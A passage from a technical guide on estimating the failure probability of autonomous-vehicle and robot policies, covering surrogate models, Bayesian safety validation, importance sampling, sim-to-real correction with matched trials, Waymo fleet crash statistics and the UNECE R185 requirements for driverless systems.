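Suppose the following car drives in fog, the lead driver brakes hard, and the tester varies only the road friction, from 0.05 to 0.45 in steps of 0.05. The outcome is the stopping margin, the gap left when the car has stopped. After a collision the margin is negative, and its size is the extra distance the car would have needed. The tester switches off the sensor noise, so repeated rollouts at the same friction give the same margin.

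Before the first rollout, the model predicts a margin of 0 metres everywhere, with a standard deviation of 10 metres. The correlation ρ between two settings halves with every 0.1 of difference in friction. After one rollout with margin y, the model gives these values for any other setting:

prediction = ρ × y

standard deviation = 10 × √(1 − ρ²)

If the car stops with 12 metres to spare at a friction of 0.35, the predicted margin at 0.25 is 6 metres, with a standard deviation of 8.7 metres. If a second rollout, at 0.15, ends in a collision with a margin of −4 metres, the prediction at 0.25 becomes 0.4 × 12 + 0.4 × (−4) = 3.2 metres.

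With more rollouts, the model needs a matrix K of the covariances between all tested settings and a row k of the covariances between the new setting and the tested ones. If y now lists all the observed margins:

prediction = k K⁻¹ y

variance = 10² − k K⁻¹ kᵀ

After the two rollouts, the model gives:

| Friction | Predicted margin (m) | Standard deviation (m) | Chance of a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
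| 0.05 | −2.0 | 8.7 | 59% |
| 0.10 | −2.8 | 7.1 | 66% |
| 0.15 (tested) | −4.0 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.20 | −0.4 | 6.8 | 52% |
| 0.25 | 3.2 | 7.7 | 34% |
| 0.30 | 7.2 | 6.8 | 15% |
| 0.35 (tested) | 12.0 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.40 | 8.5 | 7.1 | 12% |
| 0.45 | 6.0 | 8.7 | 24% |

The model contains no physics. It predicts a better margin at 0.05 than at 0.15, even though the road is more slippery at 0.05, because its predictions return to their starting value of zero as they get farther from the tests.

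### Choosing the next rollout

A tester looking for the worst setting can subtract the standard deviation from the predicted margin and test where the result is lowest. Here the lowest result is −10.7 metres, at a friction of 0.05. Subtracting a larger multiple of the standard deviation makes the search explore more.

A tester who wants to find the boundary of the failure region would choose 0.20, where the chance of a collision is closest to 50%.

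Bayesian quadrature chooses tests to reduce the uncertainty about an average over p(θ). The variance formula does not contain the observed margins, so the tester can calculate in advance how much uncertainty a rollout would remove. If all nine friction values are equally likely, the average margin currently has a standard deviation of 2.9 metres. A rollout at 0.25 would reduce it the most, to 2.4. A rollout at 0.05 or 0.45, where the individual predictions are least certain, would reduce it only to 2.5. Paul and colleagues make the same point in general terms, and in their experiments testing the most uncertain setting worked less well.

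The average margin, like an average return, can hide collisions. In the example, the average margin is about 3 metres, although the car has already collided once. The tester estimates the failure probability by averaging the last column of the table, which gives 40% for these roads in fog with hard braking.

### Bayesian safety validation

Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, deal with systems that report only whether they passed. They convert each failure into a fixed positive number and each pass into the negative of that number, then fit a Gaussian process to these values. A logistic function turns each prediction into a value f̂ between 0 and 1. The predicted boundary between passes and failures is where f̂ equals 0.5.

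In every round, the method refits the model and chooses three settings, one by each of these rules:

| Purpose | Setting chosen |
|---|---|
| Explore | Highest σ × p(θ)^(1/t) |
| Refine the boundary | Highest [f̂(1 − f̂) + 0.1σ] × p(θ)^(1/t) |
| Sample failures | Random draw, weighted by p(θ), from settings where f̂ + 0.1σ is at least 0.5 |

Here σ is the model's standard deviation and t is the round number. The table leaves out a tuning constant. The term f̂(1 − f̂) is largest on the predicted boundary. The exponent 1/t makes the first rounds concentrate on likely conditions. In round 1, a setting 100 times less probable than another scores 100 times lower, but by round 10 it scores only 1.6 times lower.

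The method estimates P_F differently for deterministic and stochastic systems. If the same setting always gives the same outcome, the method evaluates the fitted model at 250,000 grid points and adds up the probability of those it classifies as failures. The real outcomes affect this estimate only because the model is fitted to them. If outcomes vary, the method samples test settings at random according to their scores, which gives each setting a known importance weight, and uses these weights to average the real outcomes. It divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of rollouts, which causes a small bias that disappears as the number of rollouts grows.

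#### Tests with a known answer

Moss and colleagues first tested their method on three artificial problems with two parameters each. It came close to the true P_F in fewer than 1,000 evaluations on all three, and in about 100 on two of them. On one problem, random sampling found no failures in 252,500 evaluations.

They also fitted the same model to 999 points chosen in other ways. The table shows the relative error of the resulting estimates of P_F:

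| Choice of points | Curved failure region | Two square regions | Three rounded regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform random | 26% | 17% | 4.9% |
| Latin hypercube | 45% | 24% | 10% |
| Sobol sequence | 51% | 27% | 0.8% |
| Grid | 58% | 26% | 0.3% |
| The three rules | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.1% |

On the curved region, the model fitted to the Latin hypercube classified 99.2% of the parameter space correctly, but its estimate of P_F was off by 45%. The few settings it misclassified must have accounted for much of the failure probability. High classification accuracy over the whole space therefore does not show that the estimate of P_F is accurate.

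Another experiment compared the rules using 90 evaluations on the two square regions. The boundary rule alone had an error of 94%, because it tended to refine one region and miss the other. Exploration alone had an error of 4.4%, compared with 3.6% for all three rules together, but with only five runs of each, that difference could be chance. Using all three rules is clearly better for finding failures, which made up 30% of evaluations, compared with 4% for exploration alone.

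#### Random outcomes and a runway detector

To test the method on a policy with random outcomes, Moss and colleagues used a simulated agent that is uncertain of its position on a line. The agent has to move towards a light, where its position readings become accurate, then return to the origin and stop. It fails if it never stops, which happened in about 41 of 100,000 random rollouts (0.04%), compared with 9% of the rollouts chosen by the method. The method's estimates of the failure probability also varied less than those from random sampling with the same number of rollouts. The reference value for this probability has a relative error of about 16%, so comparing the estimates with it can show only rough agreement.

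The practical test used a neural network that finds the runway in images from an aircraft's camera. The two parameters were the angle of approach and the distance to the runway, and a failure was an image in which the network missed the runway. Of 999 simulated images, 571 were failures, whereas random sampling would be expected to produce about six. The estimated P_F was 0.0058 and had settled after just over 400 images.

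Nobody knows the true value for this detector. About 17,000 random images would have been enough to estimate it with a relative error of 10%, a useful check on the model if the simulator could produce that many. The test also didn't vary the weather or the time of day, and Moss and colleagues suggest adding both. They reported that the work was supplementing the US Federal Aviation Administration's certification of an autonomous cargo aircraft.

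### Choosing a policy and its tests together

The methods so far evaluate one finished policy. Paul and colleagues' method, ALOQ, searches for the policy with the highest average return. It fits a single Gaussian process to the return as a function of both the policy's parameters and θ, so a collision by one policy also lowers the predicted return for similar policies in similar conditions.

Each round has four steps:

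1. For each candidate policy, average the predicted return over p(θ) and calculate the uncertainty of that average.
2. Choose the policy with the highest average plus a multiple of its uncertainty.
3. Choose the θ that would most reduce the uncertainty about this policy's average, and run the simulator.
4. Run the policy that now looks best once more, at a θ chosen in the same way.

The last step guards against a policy that looks good only because the model has overestimated it.

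A standard Gaussian process assumes that returns change about equally fast everywhere, so it has difficulty modeling the abrupt drop in return that a collision can cause. ALOQ therefore stretches each input axis where returns change quickly and compresses it elsewhere. It scales each input to between 0 and 1, then applies the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution with two parameters fitted to the data. For example, the function 1 − (1 − x)⁵ expands the first tenth of the range to 41% of the new axis and shrinks the upper half to 3%. Stretching makes a steep slope gentler, but it cannot remove a true jump. Because ALOQ stretches each axis separately, it also cannot follow a diagonal boundary, such as one that depends on speed and friction together.

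#### Robots with rare accidents

Paul and colleagues tested ALOQ on a simulated robot arm that has to reach a target. In one task there may be a wall nearby, and the arm position that reaches the target exactly has a 12% chance of hitting it. In the other task, some angles of the first joint have a 5% chance of breaking it. The table gives the median expected cost of the final policy over 20 runs, where lower is better:

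| Method | Wall | Joint breakage |
|---|---|---|
| ALOQ | 8.9 | 7.7 |
| ALOQ with θ drawn at random | 16.4 | 15.4 |
| ALOQ without stretched axes | 17.3 | 18.9 |
| ALOQ without the second run | 74.1 | 17.1 |
| Gaussian process that ignores θ | 40.0 | 100.6 |
| TRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm | 28.3 | 148.0 |

Every part of ALOQ lowered the median cost, but individual runs varied. On the wall task, a quarter of the ALOQ runs had a cost of 22.3 or more, which is worse than the median for the version that draws θ at random. TRPO did not recover even with 10,000 simulator runs, because those runs included too few accidents for it to learn from.

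In a third task, the friction in the joints was unknown and the program had to estimate its distribution from earlier trials. The ALOQ policy had a very high cost in 0.2% of 1,000 simulated cases, compared with 4.2% for a policy optimised for the single most probable friction value. But only 61% of the ALOQ policy's cases were in the lowest-cost range, compared with 67% for the other policy.

Paul and colleagues also used ALOQ to choose a walking pattern for a six-legged robot whose front and back legs might be shortened or missing, which gives 81 possible combinations. The chosen pattern had a higher expected reward in simulation than the one found with random θ. In a version where only the two back legs could be damaged, the learned policy also worked well on a real robot.

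The benefit depends on the problem. On a mathematical test function without significant rare events, an earlier method by Williams, Santner and Notz reached a higher median than ALOQ (1.10 compared with 0.94). Choosing θ actively seems to help more widely, though. In a synthetic experiment in *On Practical Reinforcement Learning*, Nguyen-Tang (2021) found that choosing θ at random slowed related methods or stopped them from converging.

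Accidents in these tasks were also far more common than the following car's collisions. In the earlier comparison of two policies, collisions lowered policy A's average return by 5 points. A model fitted only to A's usual return of 10 might assign a standard deviation of 10 points to icy fog with hard braking. Since that setting has probability 0.00001, it would add only 0.0001 points to the uncertainty about the average, and ALOQ would be very unlikely to test it. ALOQ can work without a list of dangerous settings, but its model must allow for extreme returns in untested settings.

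### Letting the model propose the tests

A fitted model can also supply the proposal distribution for importance sampling. Usually, some rollouts train the model and separate ones estimate P_F. *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (Renganathan and Booth, 2026) uses the same rollouts for both.

The method needs a continuous outcome, such as a safety margin, with a threshold for failure. After each batch of rollouts, the Gaussian process gives a failure probability for every setting. The method draws ten million settings from p(θ), which takes little compute because it does not run them, and weights them by roughly this probability. It then smooths the weighted points into a proposal distribution. A share of each batch still comes directly from p(θ). This share shrinks slowly enough that the method eventually tests every region.

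To estimate P_F, the program combines the model's predictions with real outcomes:

P_F ≈ model's estimate + weighted average of (real outcome − predicted outcome)

The model's estimate uses a very large number of predictions, each of which takes little compute, and the second term uses the rollouts. If the model predicts too many failures, the second term is negative.

| Test problem | Parameters | P_F | Evaluations until accurate |
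|---|---|---|---|
| Function with four failure regions | 2 | 0.002 | about 100 |
| Same function, stricter threshold | 2 | 0.00009 | about 200 |
| Bending beam | 4 | 0.00035 | about 75 |
| Rotating shaft | 5 | 0.0000047 | under 100 |

The shaft fails about as rarely as the following car collides, yet the method needed fewer than 100 evaluations. Short formulas describe both the beam and the shaft, and their outcomes change smoothly with most inputs. A driving policy that switches between braking modes is harder for the method. Renganathan and Booth list discontinuities, discrete inputs and large numbers of parameters as its limitations.

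They also state that the combined estimate is unbiased for any number of rollouts, which is doubtful. The correction uses the same rollouts as the fit, and the Gaussian process they describe has no noise term, so it reproduces every outcome in its data exactly. The predicted and real outcomes therefore agree at the tested settings, so the correction is zero and only the model's estimate remains. The good results probably come from an accurate model, and a tester with a less accurate one could not rely on the correction. Computing the correction only from rollouts left out of the fit would solve the problem.

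### Bias and variance in one example

In the earlier case, the following car, in fog with hard braking, collides only when friction is below 0.15. If friction on icy roads is equally likely to have any value from 0.05 to 0.25, P_F is still 0.000005. If a fitted model puts the boundary at 0.18, it classifies 65% of icy settings as failures instead of 50%, and its estimate of P_F is 0.0000065, which is 30% too high. Evaluating the model at more points would not correct this error.

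The tester can instead run new rollouts in icy fog with hard braking, drawing friction from its normal range, and weight the real outcomes. This estimate is unbiased if the car never collides under other conditions, but its relative error is 22% after 20 rollouts and 10% after 100.

Combining the two works better than using either alone. The new rollouts are needed only to measure how often the model is wrong, which is 15% of the time. The estimate is again unbiased, and its relative error is 16% after 20 rollouts and 7% after 100. This relative error is smaller when the model is more accurate.

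### Where the predictions break down

Surrogates, like grid tests, scale poorly with the number of parameters. In two dimensions, 999 rollouts are equivalent to a grid with about 32 values per parameter, but in ten dimensions they are equivalent to a grid with only two. The 500-by-500 grid that Moss and colleagues use to calculate P_F would need about 31 trillion points for five parameters, so a tester would have to estimate P_F from a sample of the model's predictions instead. The computing time for an exact Gaussian process also grows with the cube of the number of rollouts, so ten times as many rollouts take about 1,000 times as long.

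Random outcomes cause a different problem because the equations Moss and colleagues give for the fit have no noise term. After a single safe rollout in icy fog with hard braking, the model would predict safety at exactly that setting, although the car collides there half the time. If a second rollout at the same setting ended in a collision, two rows of the matrix K would be identical and the equations would have no solution. Paul and colleagues avoid this by including a noise term.

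A noise term does not help if the model then divides settings into safe and unsafe at a failure rate of 50%. The software fault from the previous section causes one collision in 100,000 rollouts at the ordinary setting. Even an accurate model would count this setting as safe, because its failure rate is below 50%, and would leave out about two thirds of P_F. The weighted version of Bayesian safety validation avoids this error, but it would still need enough rollouts at the ordinary setting to observe the fault.

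The most dangerous errors are confident predictions far from any test, because testers have no obvious reason to check them. The model's standard deviation depends on both the assumed correlation and the distance to the nearest rollouts. In the friction example, the predicted chance of a collision at 0.45 was 24%. If the correlation halves with every 1.0 of friction instead of every 0.1, the predicted chance from the same two rollouts is 0.1%. Programs usually fit the correlation to the data, but a few rollouts from a region where the policy behaves smoothly can make extrapolation look safe. Testers can check for this by running some rollouts in untested regions where the model is confident and comparing the outcomes with the predictions.

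### When a surrogate is worth using

A surrogate is most useful when a rollout takes hours or needs real hardware, only a few continuous parameters matter, and the simulator returns a safety margin that changes smoothly with them. The tester can then locate the failure region with a few hundred rollouts. To support a claim about P_F, the tester should also reserve some rollouts that are not used to fit the surrogate.

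Direct sampling is simpler if rollouts take little compute or failures are fairly common. At a failure probability of 1%, about 10,000 random rollouts give a relative error of 10%, with no assumptions about how the outcome varies between settings. Direct sampling is also better if failures come mainly from randomness inside the rollout, since a model of θ cannot predict them. For the original following car, with its eight settings, a surrogate would add little, because the tester can run every setting.

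## From simulated results to a release decision

Suppose a tester runs 20 million random rollouts of the following car and counts 100 collisions. The estimate of P_F is 0.000005, with a 95% interval from about 0.000004 to 0.000006. The whole interval is below the regulator's limit of 0.00001, but it accounts only for chance within the simulation. The failure probability on real roads could lie far outside it.

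### Four sources of error

| Error | Example | True P_F | What reduces the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few rollouts | 100 collisions occurred by chance where the average is 120 | 0.000006 | More rollouts |
| Wrong p(θ) | Ice is three times as common as assumed | 0.000015 | Better weather and traffic records |
| Wrong f(θ) | In icy fog with hard braking, the real car collides in 90% of cases instead of 50% | 0.000009 | Matched real and simulated trials |
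| Missing parameter | One drive in 1,000 has a dirty camera, and 1% of those drives end in a collision | 0.000015 | Hazard analysis and real driving |

More rollouts reduce only the first error. With 2 billion rollouts, the interval would shrink to between 0.0000049 and 0.0000051, but the estimate could still be wrong by a factor of three.

The errors can also combine. If ice is three times as common as assumed and the real car collides in 90% of the dangerous cases, P_F is 0.000027. Errors in opposite directions can cancel, as when a simulator makes ice too slippery and the tester underestimates how common ice is. The estimate of P_F then looks right, but it will be wrong in a region with a different climate.

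### When the operating distribution is wrong

If 3% of drives take place on ice instead of 1%, the failing combination has probability 0.03 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.00003, and P_F triples to 0.000015. The tester can calculate this without new rollouts. But the tester usually doesn't know the true distribution and can only bound how far it might differ from the assumed one.

One common measure of the difference is the total variation distance:

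TV = ½ × Σ |true p(θ) − assumed p(θ)|

The total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions can give to any set of conditions. Since f(θ) is between 0 and 1, P_F can be wrong by at most TV. A distance of 0.001 therefore permits an error of up to 0.001, which is 200 times the following car's estimated P_F. If one drive in 1,000 takes place in icy fog with hard braking instead of on a dry, clear road, P_F rises to 0.000505, about 100 times the estimate. If the car always collided in those conditions, P_F would rise by the full 0.001.

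A limit on the density ratio, true p(θ) divided by assumed p(θ), is much more useful for rare failures. If the ratio is at most R at every setting, then:

true P_F = Σ true p(θ) f(θ) ≤ R × Σ assumed p(θ) f(θ) = R × assumed P_F

If ice becomes three times as common, the ratio is 3 for every icy setting and about 0.98 for every dry one, so P_F can at most triple. The total variation distance for the same change is 0.02, and a bound based on it would allow P_F to be as high as about 0.02.

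However, the limit has to hold for every combination of conditions. Ice, fog and hard braking could each occur as often as assumed, but with fog and hard braking always present when the road is icy. The failing combination would then be 1,000 times as common as assumed, and P_F would be 0.005. The limit also fails for conditions with an assumed probability of zero. If the assumed distribution contains no snow, the ratio for snow is infinite, and the test results don't bound the risk in snow.

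### Correcting a simulator with matched trials

To measure the simulator's own error, the tester can run the same settings in simulation and in reality. Let X be the simulated outcome and Y the real one. The tester runs N simulations, plus n matched pairs, and calculates:

estimate = average of X over the N simulations + average of (Y − X) over the n pairs

The second term corrects the simulator's bias. If the settings in both groups come from the same distribution, the estimate is unbiased however wrong the simulator is. If the groups are also independent, then:

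variance = Var(X)/N + Var(Y − X)/n

With real trials alone, the variance would be Var(Y)/n. Suppose a car attempts a difficult braking manoeuvre on a test track, and the outcomes have these probabilities:

| | Simulated car fails | Simulated car passes |
|---|---|---|
| Real car fails | 12% | 8% |
| Real car passes | 3% | 77% |

The real failure rate is 20% and the simulated one is 15%. Var(Y) is 0.16 and Var(Y − X) is 0.1075. With 100 real trials alone, the standard error is 4.0 percentage points. With 100 matched pairs and 10,000 further simulations, it is 3.3 points, the same as 147 real trials alone would give. A million simulations would only raise that equivalent to 149, because the remaining error comes from the pairs.

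The correction removes a constant bias, but unpredictable disagreement between simulated and real outcomes increases the standard error. If the outcomes in this example were unrelated, the standard error would be 5.4 points, and the tester would do better to ignore the simulator. When X and Y have equal variance, simulation helps only if their correlation is above 0.5.

#### A robot arm and 120 toy objects

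Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tested this approach on a robot arm that picks up objects and puts them on a plate or in a box. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and used software to build a 3D model of each from a single photograph. They scored each attempt from 0 (no grasp) to 1 (complete success), and averaged each simulated score over 20 slightly different starting positions to reduce the effect of chance.

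They evaluated two policies. One was a diffusion policy that had learned only to put a tomato on a plate. The other was π0, a general-purpose robot model that they had trained further on seven objects. Each analysis used 60 matched pairs, along with hundreds or thousands of simulations of other objects:

| Policy | Starting positions | Correlation between real and simulated scores | Real trials saved |
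|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 5, averaged for each object | 0.72 | over 25% |
| π0 | 4 | 0.59 | over 20% |
| π0 | 3 | −0.05 | none |

For the diffusion policy, 700 extra simulations narrowed the 90% confidence interval from 0.187 to 0.16. The gain is modest considering how much work it takes to model the objects, cameras and lighting.

The two results for π0 differ only in whether the hardest starting position was included. The simulator correctly ranked this position as hardest, but within the three easier ones it couldn't predict where the real robot would do better or worse. A high correlation over a broad range of conditions therefore doesn't show that a simulator is accurate within a narrower range. A driving simulator might correctly rate ice as more dangerous than a dry road but fail to predict which drives on ice end in a collision.

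Badithela and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the objects in the extra simulations come from the same distribution as the real ones. In their experiments, the extra objects came from a separate online collection. The researchers removed object types with no real counterpart, but the remaining objects could still be easier or harder than the real ones, and the matched pairs cannot correct for that.

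They also examined a related method, from work on self-driving cars, that adjusts the weight given to simulated results. In a test where a second simulator stood in for reality, the method's intervals tended to contain the true value less often as the number of simulations grew. Before recommending a method, testers therefore need to check how often its intervals contain the true value, as well as how narrow they are.

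#### Rejecting a policy is easier than approving one

When failures are common, even an imperfect simulator can be enough to rule out release. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the open-source driving system Autoware.Universe in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. The system showed only 6 of the 14 required driving skills and crashed about once every 330 miles. They put this at roughly 1,000 times the rate of an average human driver, so the conclusion would hold unless the test enormously overstated the crash rate.

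For the following car, by contrast, if the tester draws 100 settings from p(θ) and runs each in simulation and on a real road, all 200 runs will almost certainly be safe. The measured correction and its sample variance are then both zero, which makes the simulator look perfect. But by the rule of three, the real car could still fail in up to 3% of drives in which the simulated one is safe, which is 6,000 times the estimated P_F.

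The tester learns more from real trials in the conditions where the simulator predicts failures. Suppose the real car hits a soft dummy vehicle in 11 of 20 track trials with ice, artificial fog and hard braking. The 95% interval for f(θ) at that setting is 32% to 77%. If the car fails nowhere else, P_F is between 0.0000032 and 0.0000077, which is still below the regulator's limit.

These trials don't show whether the real car fails where the simulated one is safe. The J-turn study ran its two real-car trials only where the simulation predicted success, so it doesn't show whether the real car would succeed where the simulation predicts failure. A tester should include both kinds of setting, but a few hundred safe trials in ordinary conditions can only rule out failure rates above about 1%.

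Missing parameters are harder still, because a track test usually recreates only conditions that someone has thought of. According to guidance from the University of York, simulation is less suited to arguing that a system can cope with unknown triggering conditions, so some tests with real vehicles will always be necessary. Even these tests give only a rough limit on how often missing conditions occur. If engineers review 10,000 representative road drives and find no relevant condition that the simulator lacks, such conditions could still occur in up to 0.03% of drives, which is 60 times the following car's P_F.

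### Evidence from driverless fleets

A large fleet on public roads avoids the simulator's errors altogether. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. It compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same areas, whether or not the Waymo car was at fault:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
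|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Chance cannot explain these differences. The last row corresponds to about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. At 95% confidence, a count of three is compatible with a long-run average of up to about nine, which is still about 85% below the human figure.

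Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported and raises the human rate accordingly. Without that adjustment, Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower than the human rate, so the result for injuries doesn't depend on the adjustment either. The other two rows contain no such adjustment.

Waymo's four main outcomes have no separate category for deaths. At the 2013 national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, about three people would die in 271 million miles. A fleet with no deaths over that distance would still be slightly short of the 275 million miles they calculated. If a fleet's true death rate were 80% below the human rate, it would have a 55% chance of completing 275 million miles without a death. It would have an 87% chance of passing a longer test of 578 million miles that allows up to two deaths. The national rate is also an imperfect benchmark because it includes motorways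 and rural roads, whereas Waymo's comparison covers city streets.

Waymo's cars have therefore driven enough miles to show whether they have fewer injury, airbag and serious crashes than human drivers in these areas, but not yet whether they have fewer fatal ones. The evidence is weaker for individual cities. In Atlanta, Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same 8.6 million miles. At the human rate, Waymo would have had a 15% chance of having none.

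#### How independent the evidence is

Most of the evidence comes from Waymo's own data. Its researchers published their method in peer-reviewed papers, including *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covers 56.7 million miles. The crash counts come from reports that companies must file with NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, and Waymo publishes the data needed to repeat the analysis. An earlier paper found an 80% reduction in injury crashes over 7.1 million miles, and the figure has barely changed while the mileage has grown 38-fold.

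*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. The analysis found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers overall. Compared with drivers of the latest cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so the age of the human drivers' cars probably doesn't explain the whole difference. But the insurer Swiss Re did the analysis with Waymo, so it isn't fully independent.

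*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) describes a study by Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) that matched 2,100 accidents involving automated vehicles with 35,113 involving human-driven vehicles. The automated vehicles were less likely to have an accident in most of the matched situations. However, the study combined driverless cars with cars that only assist a driver, so the results don't apply directly to a driverless fleet.

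Waymo's improvement over human drivers is smaller for front-to-rear crashes than for crashes between vehicles at intersections. It had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with an expected 169 for human drivers, and 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404. Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes but only about a sixth of the human ones. As *Where ADS Crashes Differ* explains, a crash type that falls by less than the total becomes a larger share of what remains. The figures include crashes in which another driver ran into the Waymo car, so they don't show that its software is poor at following other cars.

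#### What the mileage cannot show

Waymo's results apply to the roads and weather in which its cars drove. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drove only on urban roads that Waymo had mapped beforehand. According to Waymo, the cities in its 2025 data have no appreciable snowfall, and the comparison doesn't adjust for the time of day. A fleet of following cars could drive hundreds of millions of miles in Phoenix and Los Angeles without encountering icy fog.

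The mileage also comes from many versions of the software. Waymo combines them because splitting the data would leave too few crashes for each version. The combined record is good evidence about the company's development process but weaker evidence about the newest release. Strigini points out that the usual mileage calculations assume that neither the system nor its use changes, which is normally false. Waymo decides whether a release is safe enough before releasing it, using a safety case, which is a structured argument backed by evidence. It doesn't use the crash comparison for this decision.

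### What current rules require

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The regulation, provisionally numbered 185, is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the participating countries six months to object to the draft. It will take effect at the end of that period, in January 2027, unless more than one fifth of them object. A parallel text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, serves countries with other approval systems.

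Manufacturers will need an audited safety management system, a safety case, and a process for monitoring and reporting problems after release. They will also have to show that their test environments are credible, a requirement that UN News (2026) reports covers virtual testing tools. According to session records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, the rules rely more on these elements than on strict tests with pass/fail criteria. A manufacturer therefore cannot satisfy them just by reporting a P_F below some official limit. It must also argue that the remaining risk is reasonable and explain why its evidence is credible.

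Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the regulation's provisions on coverage. In the safety case, the manufacturer has to explain how it selected its scenarios and state the metrics and targets it used to judge whether they cover the operating conditions. Assessors then consider simulation, track tests and road tests together, so one can fill gaps in another. Foretellix, which sells tools for measuring coverage, concludes that miles driven are not evidence. The passages it quotes don't support that conclusion, since real-world testing is one of the three required sources.

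The quoted provisions let the manufacturer choose the metric, and the choice matters. For example, the J-turn search reached 100% on one coverage index but missed two groups of accepted settings. Coverage also supports claims about untested settings only if the policy behaves consistently between tests. Li and colleagues found that most of the autopilots they tested did not, and therefore concluded that testing cannot currently provide strong enough guarantees for essential properties of such systems.

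The limits of simulation also need to be documented. A proposed amendment to the global text, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require manufacturers to record the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. European Union rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, already contain criteria for assessing results from virtual tests. In the United States, NHTSA (2026) sought public comment on the draft global text to help decide the government's position.

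### What a validation report must state

A reader should be able to see how each of the four errors could affect the result. For the following car, the main entries might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Policy | Exact software version, unchanged throughout the test |
| Simulator | Version, settings and known limits, such as a fog model that nobody has checked beyond 100 metres |
| Parameters | Ice, fog and hard braking; sensor noise varies at random; no snow or dirty cameras |
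| Operating distribution | 1% ice, 5% fog and 2% hard braking, assumed independent, with the source of each figure |
| Failure | Any contact with the lead car |
| Sampling | 20 million random rollouts, a number chosen in advance |
| Result | 100 collisions; P_F = 0.000005; 95% interval 0.000004 to 0.000006, for sampling error only |
| Other distributions | P_F = 0.000015 with three times as much ice; 0.00005 if half of icy drives are foggy |
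| Real trials | 11 collisions in 20 trials in icy fog with hard braking, compared with 50% in simulation |
| Known failures | Collisions in icy fog with hard braking, not yet repaired |

If the tester used importance sampling, the report should also give the proposal distribution and the largest weight. If a surrogate model produced the estimate, the report should give the model's error on rollouts not used to fit it. The report should list results from an adversarial search separately. It should also include searches that found nothing and abandoned tests, since leaving them out would make the successful ones look more convincing.

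In this example, the report doesn't support release everywhere. P_F is below the limit of 0.00001 under the assumed distribution, but not if ice is three times as common or often coincides with fog. If the collision rate in the failing conditions is 77%, the upper end of the real trials, the car stays within the limit only if at most 1.3% of drives are on ice. This calculation assumes that ice, fog and hard braking are independent. A regulator could approve the car for regions where weather records support both the 1.3% ceiling and the independence assumption or, if tests show that the car recognises icy fog in time, require it to stop in those conditions.

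### Retesting after a change

If only the operating conditions change, the tester can reweight the old rollouts, as long as they include enough of the conditions that have become more common. New conditions, such as snow, need new rollouts and probably new real trials, because a simulator that models ice accurately may still model snow on a camera lens poorly.

After release, the operator can check p(θ) much sooner than P_F. If the assumed 1% of drives are on ice, 10,000 drives should include about 100 icy ones. If 300 are icy, the assumption is clearly wrong, even though the expected number of collisions over those 10,000 drives is only 0.15. The operator can therefore set a rule in advance, such as suspending service in any region where more than 1.3% of drives are on ice, instead of waiting for a crash.

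A software update changes f(θ), so reweighting cannot help, but the team may not have to repeat every rollout. If the old rollouts recorded everything the policy observed, engineers can feed those observations to the new version and compare its actions with the old ones. If every action in a rollout matches, the rollout would have unfolded the same way and its result is still valid. The team reruns the others with the same θ and random seed. If an update affects only driving in fog, for example, about 1 million of the 20 million rollouts need repeating.

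This shortcut requires a simulator that reproduces runs exactly, and Bulat and colleagues found that CARLA did not always do this. It also doesn't apply to rollouts that an adversary designed to exploit the old version. The matched real trials may need repeating too, because the gap between simulation and reality can vary with the policy under test, as Badithela and colleagues note. For example, if the update makes the car brake later on ice, the result depends more on the simulator's tyre model, and the old track trials may no longer show how accurate that model is.
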